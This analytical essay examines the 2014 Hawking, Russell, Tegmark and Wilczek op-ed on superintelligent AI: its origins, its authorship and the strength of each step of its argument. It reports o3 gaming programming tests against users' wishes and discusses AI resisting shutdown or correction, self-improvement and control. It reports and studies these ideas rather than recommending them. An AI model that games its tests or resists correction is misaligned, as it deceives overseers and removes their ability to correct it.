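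The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the speakers, described the panel on her blog within weeks. The organisers had scheduled it for a Friday afternoon, after the last research talks, and several speakers wondered whether anyone would come. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, reports that the hall was full, fuller than for many plenary lectures. The speakers argued over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Google's work on driverless cars, was extremely optimistic. As Bryson remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to think hard and organise themselves as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than physicists had. Bryson would have called the topic AI ethics, but Russell resisted the label.

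In November Russell gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people with no scientific training. He describes it in *Human Compatible* as the first time he tried out his ideas in public. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future:

- everyone dies, for example in an asteroid impact or a pandemic
- everyone lives forever, because medicine defeats ageing
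- people invent faster-than-light travel and conquer the universe
- a superior alien civilisation visits
- people invent superintelligent AI

He chose AI because it would help people avoid physical catastrophes and achieve eternal life and fast travel, if those were possible. He also thought its arrival would be much like that of the aliens but more likely, and that people would have some say in it. Then he asked the audience to imagine that the aliens had sent notice that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He writes that "pandemonium" wouldn't begin to describe the reaction, whereas the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming at best. He finished with the line about AI being the biggest event and perhaps the last.

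Russell was recalling this talk almost six years later, so his account is worth checking. He is right about the closing line, since the Beijing slides show that he was using it three months before Dulwich. "In public for the first time" is also accurate if an audience of AI researchers doesn't count as the public. The alien comparison is less certain. It is not in the Beijing slides, and the slides that do include it, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, date from after the op-ed. In those, the aliens send an e-mail and humanity's automatic reply says that it is out of the office. The only evidence that Russell thought of the comparison before April 2014 is his own memory, which is probably right because the comparison suits his list of five so well.

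The best record of Russell's views just before the op-ed comes from GiveWell, an American charity evaluator that spoke to him seven weeks earlier while looking into the social effects of AI. *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) is a set of notes that GiveWell's staff compiled, so the wording may not be his. He thought that AI's effects were likely to be positive on balance but could vary enormously. Companies could make billions from marginal improvements, so he expected a race like the one over nuclear weapons, and regulators might struggle to keep up. He saw little research on the risks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which he advised, was trying to turn abstract theorising into technical questions but had barely started.

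He gave GiveWell several reasons for the neglect. For years the subject had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, "usually lacking strong technical credentials", and some people still didn't take it seriously. AI experts tended to hear talk of risk as an attack on their field by people afraid of technology. Working on distant dangers also took time away from current projects. But the main obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework to work in.

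Russell argued that a designer can't simply write down everything people value as a formula for a machine to maximise, because the best outcome by the formula might be unacceptable to people. Training the machine with rewards doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to define when to give them. Russell also wondered whether a very powerful theorem-prover, a program that only checks whether statements are true, could show that a superintelligent agent's design was safe. That would work only if someone could define "safe" formally, and experts disagreed about whether anyone could. He suggested taking about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two, then allowing a few years for them to publish a framework and some results. He thought government science agencies were likely to pay for a full programme only after that.

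In February Russell had described a field that would not have known where to begin, but the op-ed makes the neglect look much simpler. It asks whether the experts are "doing everything possible to ensure the best outcome" and answers "Wrong", as if they only had to start paying attention. A column for general readers had little room to explain the difficulty, but leaving it out makes the op-ed's complaint about the experts a little unfair.

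The notes also help explain the op-ed's sentence on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. A 2013 e-mail from Human Rights Watch drew Russell into the debate over these weapons, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*. He told GiveWell that the United Nations, Human Rights Watch and a committee of specialists supported a ban, and the op-ed names the first two as advocates of a treaty. Both statements overstate the UN's position. Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to its Human Rights Council, had called for a moratorium in 2013, but the UN as a whole had not backed a treaty. The shared error suggests that the op-ed's sentence came from Russell.

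### The film's part

The film went on general release on Friday 18 April, according to *Transcendance* (2014), a blog post by a guest at the Los Angeles premiere. The op-ed appeared the next day.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls being at a conference in Iceland that April when National Public Radio called to ask for an interview about the film, which had just come out in the United States. He had read only plot summaries and reviews, because he was living in Paris, where it would not open until June. On his way home he had to stop in Boston for a Defense Department meeting, so he took a taxi from the airport to the nearest cinema showing the film. He sat in the second row and shrank down in his seat as he watched activists shoot a Berkeley professor of AI for working on superintelligence.

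The dates make it unlikely that the events in this story led to the op-ed, although he mentions the op-ed just after telling it. He would have had to take the call, fly to Boston, see the film and agree on a text with three co-authors in little more than a day. The International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics met in Reykjavik from 22 to 25 April that year. If that was the conference he meant, he saw the film after the op-ed had come out. The radio interview was probably the one that Science Friday broadcast on 9 May.

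The op-ed says little about the film, although Russell calls it "a review of *Transcendence*". It refers to the film three times: in the opening sentence, in a remark that a real transition might go differently, and in a clause giving the name Johnny Depp's character uses for the singularity. It leaves out the plot, the uploading of Will's mind and any opinion of the film. Someone who had seen only a trailer could have written all three references. It is unknown whether or when Tegmark, Hawking and Wilczek saw the film.

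The film therefore determined when the op-ed appeared and how it began. It also gave a newspaper a reason to print an argument that had been available for over a year, and readers a reason to look at it. Russell writes that from then on he was "publicly committed" to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

### Two versions and a new institute

The Huffington Post's headline was "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines". The Independent's headline, on Thursday 1 May, began with Hawking's name and a colon, as if he alone were speaking. It continued "Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence" and ended with the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" Naming only Hawking affected how other newspapers reported the op-ed.

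The texts differ in about a dozen places, as a comparison with *Beware of Super Machines* (2014), a blog's copy of the Huffington Post version, makes clear. These are the main changes:

| | Huffington Post, 19 April | The Independent, 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
| Dismissing the machines | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
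| What the aliens send | "a text message" | "a message" |
| Who does the research | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
| The Cambridge centre | "Center for Existential Risk" | "Centre for the Study of Existential Risk" |
| Who should act | "All of us -- not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

The Independent's version gets the Cambridge centre's name right and makes the institutes sound slightly more substantial, but these differences don't alter the argument.

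One of those institutes, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), had barely been founded when the op-ed appeared. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates its founding to March 2014, while the institute's own *Our history* gives May, the month of its launch event at MIT. Perhaps the founders agreed to start it in March and announced it in May. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) was still introducing it as a newcomer on 31 May. The op-ed came out five weeks before the launch and seems to have been FLI's first mention in the general press. It described FLI as one of the few places doing serious research on AI's dangers, though FLI can hardly have done any by then.

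The author notes in both versions describe Tegmark as a physics professor who wrote *Our Mathematical Universe*. They don't mention that he co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), or that he, Hawking and Russell were advisers to the Cambridge centre. Wikipedia lists Hawking, Russell and Wilczek among FLI's scientific advisers, though it is unclear whether they had joined by April. If they had, all four authors were recommending an institute they belonged to. A newspaper would normally print such ties beneath an article that praises the organisations involved. The Future of Humanity Institute told its readers that the op-ed cited its work, but the op-ed only named the institute.

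### Who drafted what

None of the four seems to have published an account of how they divided the writing, so the only way to tell who wrote a passage is to compare it with what each man wrote elsewhere. The paragraph on particles, Good and Vinge is mostly Tegmark's. Russell wrote the two sentences saying that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. He probably wrote the sentence on weapons too.

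The opening paragraphs on progress and benefits also sound like Russell. He had mentioned a race in his Beijing slides, but most of the evidence dates from after the op-ed. The op-ed's claim that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence appears again, almost word for word, in an open letter of January 2015, which *AI Magazine* printed among its *Letters to the Editor*. Slashdot's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* reports that Russell drafted that letter. He repeated the idea in *Human Compatible*, and in another set of slides, *AI*, he hoped for an end to "war, disease, poverty", the same three evils as in the op-ed. He may have written the passage in 2014, or he may have liked a colleague's sentence and reused it.

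The reference to *The Second Machine Age*, a book on automation and the economy, could have come from any of the four. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who wrote the book, worked at MIT, as did Tegmark and Wilczek, and McAfee spoke alongside Wilczek at FLI's launch in May. No passage can be clearly attributed to Wilczek or Hawking, who may have rewritten every line or only agreed to sign.

It is also unclear who thought of using the film. Tegmark is the most likely candidate. He had written for the Huffington Post in January, he had a new institute to introduce, and the headline's word "complacency" resembles the language of the 2013 essay, where he twice called people "complacent", although an editor may have chosen the headline. The Huffington Post listed him second, after Hawking, but that is weak evidence, and The Independent listed the four alphabetically.

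The public credited the op-ed to Hawking, whoever wrote it. In 2021 the BBC invited Russell to give the Reith Lectures, its best-known annual series of talks, and he called the first one "The Biggest Event in Human History". The BBC's announcement, reposted as *Reith Lectures 2021* (2021), explained the title with a quotation about success in creating AI that it attributed to Stephen Hawking.

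## What does the op-ed argue, and does the argument hold?

The op-ed offers little evidence beyond a few examples, so a reader has to piece its argument together from single sentences. It argues, roughly, that AI is improving quickly, that machines more capable than people are physically possible, and that such machines could improve themselves until nobody can control them. It concludes that more people should work on the problem, since hardly anyone does.

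The op-ed's conclusion holds up well, partly because it needs only modest assumptions. But the argument has two large gaps. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek don't explain why self-improvement would speed up rather than slow down, or why a very capable machine would do things people don't want.

### 1. AI is advancing fast and could bring great benefits

The op-ed calls self-driving cars, the *Jeopardy!* win and telephone assistants "merely symptoms" of an arms race in information technology, and predicts that they "will probably pale" beside what the coming decades bring. The prediction came true in about twelve years. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important unsolved problem in their field.

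The op-ed gives two reasons for the rapid progress, "unprecedented investments" and "an increasingly mature theoretical foundation". It was right about the investments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion in 2023. Theory turned out to matter much less. Most of the progress came from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. Engineers tried things and kept what worked. The op-ed mentions Siri but not deep learning, although a neural network's wide win in the main image-recognition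 contest in 2012 was a better sign of what was coming.

The op-ed bases its case for benefits on one claim, that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. If so, more intelligence should bring more of what civilisation offers, and the op-ed suggests this could include the end of war, disease and poverty. Disease is the best of these examples, because diseases often go uncured for lack of knowledge. War is the worst, because two sides with opposed interests can both become more intelligent and still fight, with better weapons. Human intelligence also produced poison gas and the hydrogen bomb, so the claim supports the op-ed's warnings about as well as its case for benefits.

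### 2. Autonomous weapons are the near-term risk and economic dislocation is the medium-term one

According to the 2014 op-ed, militaries were "considering" weapons that choose and attack their own targets. Armed forces now use AI to select targets in war, but there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate one. The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia maintained the existing laws of war cover such weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

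Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft became weaker overnight. At about two in the morning it still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. Tegmark, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, called the result "an empty agreement".

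The op-ed relies on *The Second Machine Age* for the economic risk, a "great dislocation" that had at most begun by 2025. In August of that year Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the book, published a study of American payroll records with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations that year and found that AI chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. The two results are compatible if firms mainly respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, since a study of people who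 already have jobs would miss that.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on either risk. Even if a treaty banned autonomous weapons and every displaced worker found a better job, the long-term problem would be just as serious.

### 3. No physical law prevents machines that out-compute brains

About the long term, the op-ed argues that a brain is an arrangement of particles that performs computations, and that better arrangements can exist because no law of physics rules them out. It makes this argument in a sentence that came from Tegmark's earlier essays.

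This is a good argument, though a limited one, and the engineering facts support it. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second, while signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A brain also has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. It would be surprising if evolution had reached the physical limit under those constraints.

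The argument assumes that intelligence consists of computation, which most AI researchers accept. It doesn't assume that the machine would be conscious, because a system that only behaved as though it were planning could still outplan people.

But the op-ed introduces the point with the false claim that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". The speed of light limits how fast the parts of a computer can communicate, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can solve certain problems. The argument shows only that the limits are above what the human brain can do, and they could be a little above it or far above it.

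The absence of a physical law against something also doesn't show how likely it is or when it will happen. No physical law forbids a railway tunnel under the Atlantic, but nobody is preparing for one to open. To get from "possible" to "likely within decades", Hawking and his co-authors needed evidence about what engineers were going to do, but they gave only the list of recent products in the first step.

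Russell later separated the question of when superintelligence will arrive from the question of whether to prepare for it. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main professional society for AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell replied with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, and revealed that he had chosen that answer himself. Someone can believe that superintelligence is decades away and still want people to prepare for it, as they do for climate change.

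Dafoe and Russell also warned against trusting experts who say something will never happen. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a fair warning about confident denials, but it can't show that any particular invention is near. It is also a selective example, because people forget the sceptics who were right.

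By 2026 the debate is mostly about timing. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) writes that many people who work on AI safety believe AI will soon automate its own development, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. He notes that each of these claims combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. The op-ed's physical argument supports only the views about direction.

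### 4. Machines could repeatedly improve their own design

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek call an "explosive transition" possible, drawing on I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly improve their own design. Whether the transition would be explosive depends on how long each round of improvement takes compared with the one before.

Suppose the first redesign takes 12 months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor. The time for *n* redesigns is then

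12 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) months.

| Each redesign takes | The fifth takes | The tenth takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as long as the last (*r* = 0.5) | about 3 weeks | about 17 hours | just under 24 months |
| as long as the last (*r* = 1) | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 times as long as the last (*r* = 1.5) | about 5 years | about 38 years | about 113 years |

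In the first case, even a thousand redesigns would fit into 24 months, which is what people mean by an explosion. In the last case, the machines are still improving themselves as the op-ed describes, but nobody alive at the start would live to see the tenth version.

The size of the improvements matters too. If the first redesign makes a machine 10 points better on some scale and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points, however quickly the redesigns come. For an explosion, each redesign must therefore take less time than the last, and the gains must not shrink too fast.

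A better designer works faster, which lowers *r*. But designers usually find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort, which raises *r*. Which effect is stronger is a question about what economists would call returns to research effort. The op-ed doesn't discuss it, and neither Good's argument nor the physics in the previous step can settle it.

Thinking is also only one ingredient of AI research. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need computer chips. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

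(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If AI multiplied research labour by ten and the number of chips stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. A shortage of chips would also slow a machine that redesigns itself, unless it could get more chips or find ways to need fewer experiments.

There is now some evidence about the early part of the process. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its researchers looked at internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges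 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the work.

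Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high. When AI makes a company's researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more chips for their experiments, and those chips then account for some of the speed-up. Allowing for that, he puts AI's own share below half.

The finding most relevant to the op-ed's argument is that METR's researchers saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists this among METR's main conclusions. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, today's usual name for Good's process.) The finding is evidence against a high *r*, at least for now. But one doubling of speed is roughly one step in the table, so it can't show whether the next doubling will take more or less time. The next doubling may also be hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),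 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Experts looking at this evidence still disagree. In November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which the stock of chips stays about the same but AIs keep finding more efficient ways to use it, and the loop continues for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. This might pack ten years of progress into six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, because he didn't think the evidence justified more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He thought it slightly more likely than not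 that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expected the weaknesses of current systems, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

Erdil is no longer a sceptic in the 2014 sense. In 2025 he told Patel that artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities, was about three decades away, but his median date for full automation is now 2040. Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical and argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no explosion is imminent. At the other end, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, a safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Noah Smith (2026) suspects in *Does it really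 matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the debate is the wrong way to think about AI safety.

The op-ed called an explosive transition possible, and Erdil's estimate of 10–20% is more than enough to support that claim. But readers in 2014 had no way to tell whether the chance was that large or remote.

### 5. Such machines could out-invent researchers and out-manipulate leaders

The op-ed raises the possibility of superhuman machines "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders", and developing weapons people couldn't understand. The best evidence on any of these possibilities is the mathematics that AI produced in 2026.

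In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Its model took 88 hours, according to Patel. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. On the same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, and those zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

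The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it in a day. They checked that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that exact statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Nobody yet understands it. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to write a version in ordinary mathematical language and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

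Machines have therefore out-invented human researchers at finding proofs, although people were still involved. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* article in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. People also chose the problems, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees "very little evidence" that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics.

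Patel replies that this limit matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a conjecture is often valuable mainly for the theory that people develop while working on it. AI companies want models that work, so they can use a system that tries thousands of known ideas in new combinations, even if it never produces a deep idea. This connects the mathematical results to the self-improvement in the previous step, but the comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a proof cheaply, while testing a new way of training a large model can mean training one, which takes a lot of money and time.

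There is much less evidence on manipulation. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate political and social questions online with either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and party, it was the more persuasive debater in about 64% of the cases where the two sides were not equally persuasive. But manipulating a president is much harder than slightly changing a stranger's mind in a ten-minute exchange, because a president has advisers, rivals and usually a strong wish to stay in office. A leader's opponents would also have AI. Similarly, a trader with a much cleverer AI than everyone else's can make a fortune in financial markets, but only until other traders buy the same AI.

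The op-ed warns that AI could develop weapons "we cannot even understand". The Riemann proof is the closest thing so far to a machine's invention that works but that nobody can follow. It was safe to accept because the checkers are simple programs that people understand. No equivalent checker exists for a new pathogen or a plan to win a war.

### 6. The long-term impact depends on whether AI can be controlled at all

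This is the op-ed's best line, but also the weakest point in its reasoning. Superior ability alone doesn't make a machine dangerous; a calculator is better than any person at arithmetic and is harmless. Hawking and his co-authors describe what a superhuman machine could do to people but give no reason why it would, and a reader who had just seen *Transcendence* would naturally assume that it would start seeking power.

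Russell had a better reason, part of which he had explained to GiveWell two months before the op-ed. In 2016, he and Dafoe wrote that the risk comes from releasing something that is better at pursuing objectives than the people who specified them, when its actions may be impossible to predict or undo. The risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness", they wrote. They credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem in 1960.

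Russell's usual illustration is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food. In a more technical version, published on the Edge website in November 2014, Russell argued that a machine maximising something that depends on only some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values, because nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

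For example, a machine told to maximise a factory's production might have 100 units of budget to divide between production and safety. It will spend all 100 on production. Moving one unit to safety might have prevented most of the accidents and reduced output by 1%, but the objective doesn't include accidents, so it gives the machine no reason to prevent them. The machine needs no hostility toward the workers to neglect their safety. A machine that is better at maximising will find this extreme solution more reliably.

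A bad objective in an ordinary machine is only a nuisance, because someone can switch the machine off and correct the mistake. Swoboda and colleagues set out the further steps that turn a bad objective into a threat to humanity. Whatever its final goal, an AI will probably find it useful to stay switched on, since it can't achieve anything once it's off, and to gain more money, computers and knowledge, which help with almost any task. An AI pursuing the wrong objective would therefore have reasons to resist correction. If it were also far better than people at planning and persuasion, it would probably succeed. The AI wouldn't need to hate people or be conscious. The argument does require both a flawed objective and great ability, and the op-ed supplies only the ability.

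The main objection is that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would also understand what its makers meant and act accordingly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, said in 2024 that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values", such as the wrongness of killing everyone.

The traditional answer is that a system can understand a value without having it, just as a good con artist knows exactly what his victims want. That is correct, but it only shows that this is possible, and the objection has become stronger since 2014. Engineers train systems like Claude on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward the answers that people prefer, rather than writing down an objective such as "maximise production". Such a system would know that Midas didn't want golden bread, and it usually acts on that knowledge.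 According to Patel, one important disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo was how much we can infer about much more powerful AIs from the fact that current ones are mostly "pretty nice".

There is evidence that a model can identify what people want and still not do it. In June 2025 METR described how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming tests. Asked to make a program run faster, o3 found the answer the scoring software had already computed, submitted it, and interfered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this behaviour, and it answered no every time. Training had rewarded high scores, and o3 pursued them. This is the problem Russell described, with the reward in place of the written objective. But a model that cheats on a test is very far from one that resists its makers, and nobody has shown that the first failure leads to the second.

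Russell also thinks the problem has a solution. In *Human Compatible* he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, and a 2016 paper he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel shows why this could help. Suppose a robot calculates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If it shows the owner the plan and lets her switch it off when the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot has a reason to let her keep the switch. A robot that is certain about her wishes calculates no benefit from asking. The result depends on the owner recognising a bad plan, which is hardest when the planner is much cleverer than she is.

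So it isn't settled whether people can control superhuman AI, and the op-ed was right to leave the question open. It is less convincing when it says that who controls AI matters in the short term and whether anyone can control it matters in the long term. If people do learn to control a superintelligence, who those people are will matter more than ever, because a machine that reliably obeyed one government or company could make that government or company unbeatable.

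### 7. People would prepare for aliens who said they were coming

The op-ed compares AI to a superior civilisation that sends word it will arrive "in a few decades". Humanity wouldn't answer "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", the op-ed argues, yet this is "more or less" how people are treating AI. The comparison was probably Russell's.

The comparison works as an argument about preparing under uncertainty. Nobody would know whether the aliens were friendly, and that would be a reason to start thinking right away. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre that the op-ed recommends, later gave the principle a slogan in the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

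He illustrates this with air travel. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day, and if about three a year have serious accidents, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. People expect that standard for a disaster that kills a few hundred. He says one in ten million is a very rough upper limit on the risk anyone should accept for a disaster that could kill eight billion.

An obvious objection is that this argument would forbid everything, because anyone can invent a catastrophe and give it a tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable and that in practice people have to rely on experts to tell serious dangers from invented ones. He doesn't think it applies to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

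The same reasoning applies to the objection that the argument for catastrophe has many steps and fails if any one of them is false. More steps do lower the probability: if five independent steps each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 17%. But nobody would board a plane with a 17% chance of crashing. To dismiss the danger this way, a critic would have to show that at least one step is close to impossible.

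The comparison fails in two places. First, we have no equivalent message about AI. The aliens' message makes their arrival nearly certain and gives a rough date, but the physical argument in the third step could provide neither. The closest thing in 2014 was Müller and Bostrom's survey, a set of guesses by experts who disagreed with one another. The median expert gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040.

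The second difference is that people are building AI themselves. Humanity can only get ready for the aliens, who already have their own purposes and abilities, but people choose what AI to build, how to train it, and whether to go on. Patel's guests were still arguing about this in 2026, when they discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. The difference is reassuring in one way, but it also means that humanity in the comparison would be paying for the aliens' ships, which makes its behaviour look worse.

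The op-ed also doesn't address the practical question of whether anyone can do useful safety work on a machine that doesn't exist. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect several versions of this doubt. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared such work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The AI researcher Andrew Ng said he worried about superintelligence about as much as about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied to Ng that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He said a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

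Littman's objection was the harder one to answer in 2014, since Russell himself had told GiveWell that the field had no technical framework. The objection is much weaker now because researchers can study flawed objectives in real systems, as METR did with o3. Still, the early start that the op-ed asked for had some value. Learning to control such machines might take twenty years, and nobody knows whether they will arrive in fifteen years or fifty, so waiting for a clear signal risks starting too late.

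### 8. Little serious research exists outside four institutes

The op-ed's claim that little serious research was being done outside a few small non-profit institutes was close to true in 2014. It somewhat overstated the institutes' own work, because two of those it named, the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, had barely started. Most of the research came from the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, where only a handful of staff did technical work on AI.

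Some research was happening elsewhere. Roman Yampolskiy, at the University of Louisville, was writing about how to confine dangerous AI. The physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published the argument about intermediate goals in 2008, and a small group of philosophers and engineers worked on giving machines moral rules, known as "machine ethics". Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was also active. The op-ed claimed only that there was "little" research, so these exceptions don't refute it. The field also had very little money. Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, later estimated that the whole field spent less than $2 million in 2014 and about $6.6 million in 2016.

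The statement is no longer true. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese counted the organisations that work on AI safety and estimated that they employed about 1,100 people full-time, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. His estimate for 2022 was about 400. Any such count depends on what qualifies as safety work. Teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, makes it both safer and a better product, but may do nothing about the problem that worried Russell.

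The field is still small compared with AI as a whole. More than 16,000 people attended one AI conference, NeurIPS, in December 2024. Many of the 1,100 work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are competing to build advanced AI. The 2014 op-ed described serious research as the work of non-profit institutes and didn't mention that AI companies might become some of the field's largest employers.

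## How did the press and researchers react in spring 2014?

The op-ed made little stir when the Huffington Post published it on 19 April. Most news stories about it date from 2 May or later and cite The Independent's version, so for twelve days it mainly reached people who already followed the subject. Wei, in *We should take Skynet seriously*, a blog post of 22 April, copied out a long extract and credited all four authors. (Skynet is the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.)

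The institutes that the op-ed recommended welcomed it. CSER, the Cambridge centre, announced that three of its advisers had joined a Nobel laureate to highlight "very plausible risks". The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford listed all four authors.

Russell's name was the one that startled readers on a web forum where people had argued about the dangers of AI for years. One commenter, who had met him as a student, called the op-ed a big deal because of him and gave little weight to the three physicists, who were writing outside their field. Another thought the op-ed was the biggest endorsement the cause had received, but was sorry that Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, had not signed it. Several doubted that the Huffington Post was a good place for it, because the site also ran celebrity gossip.

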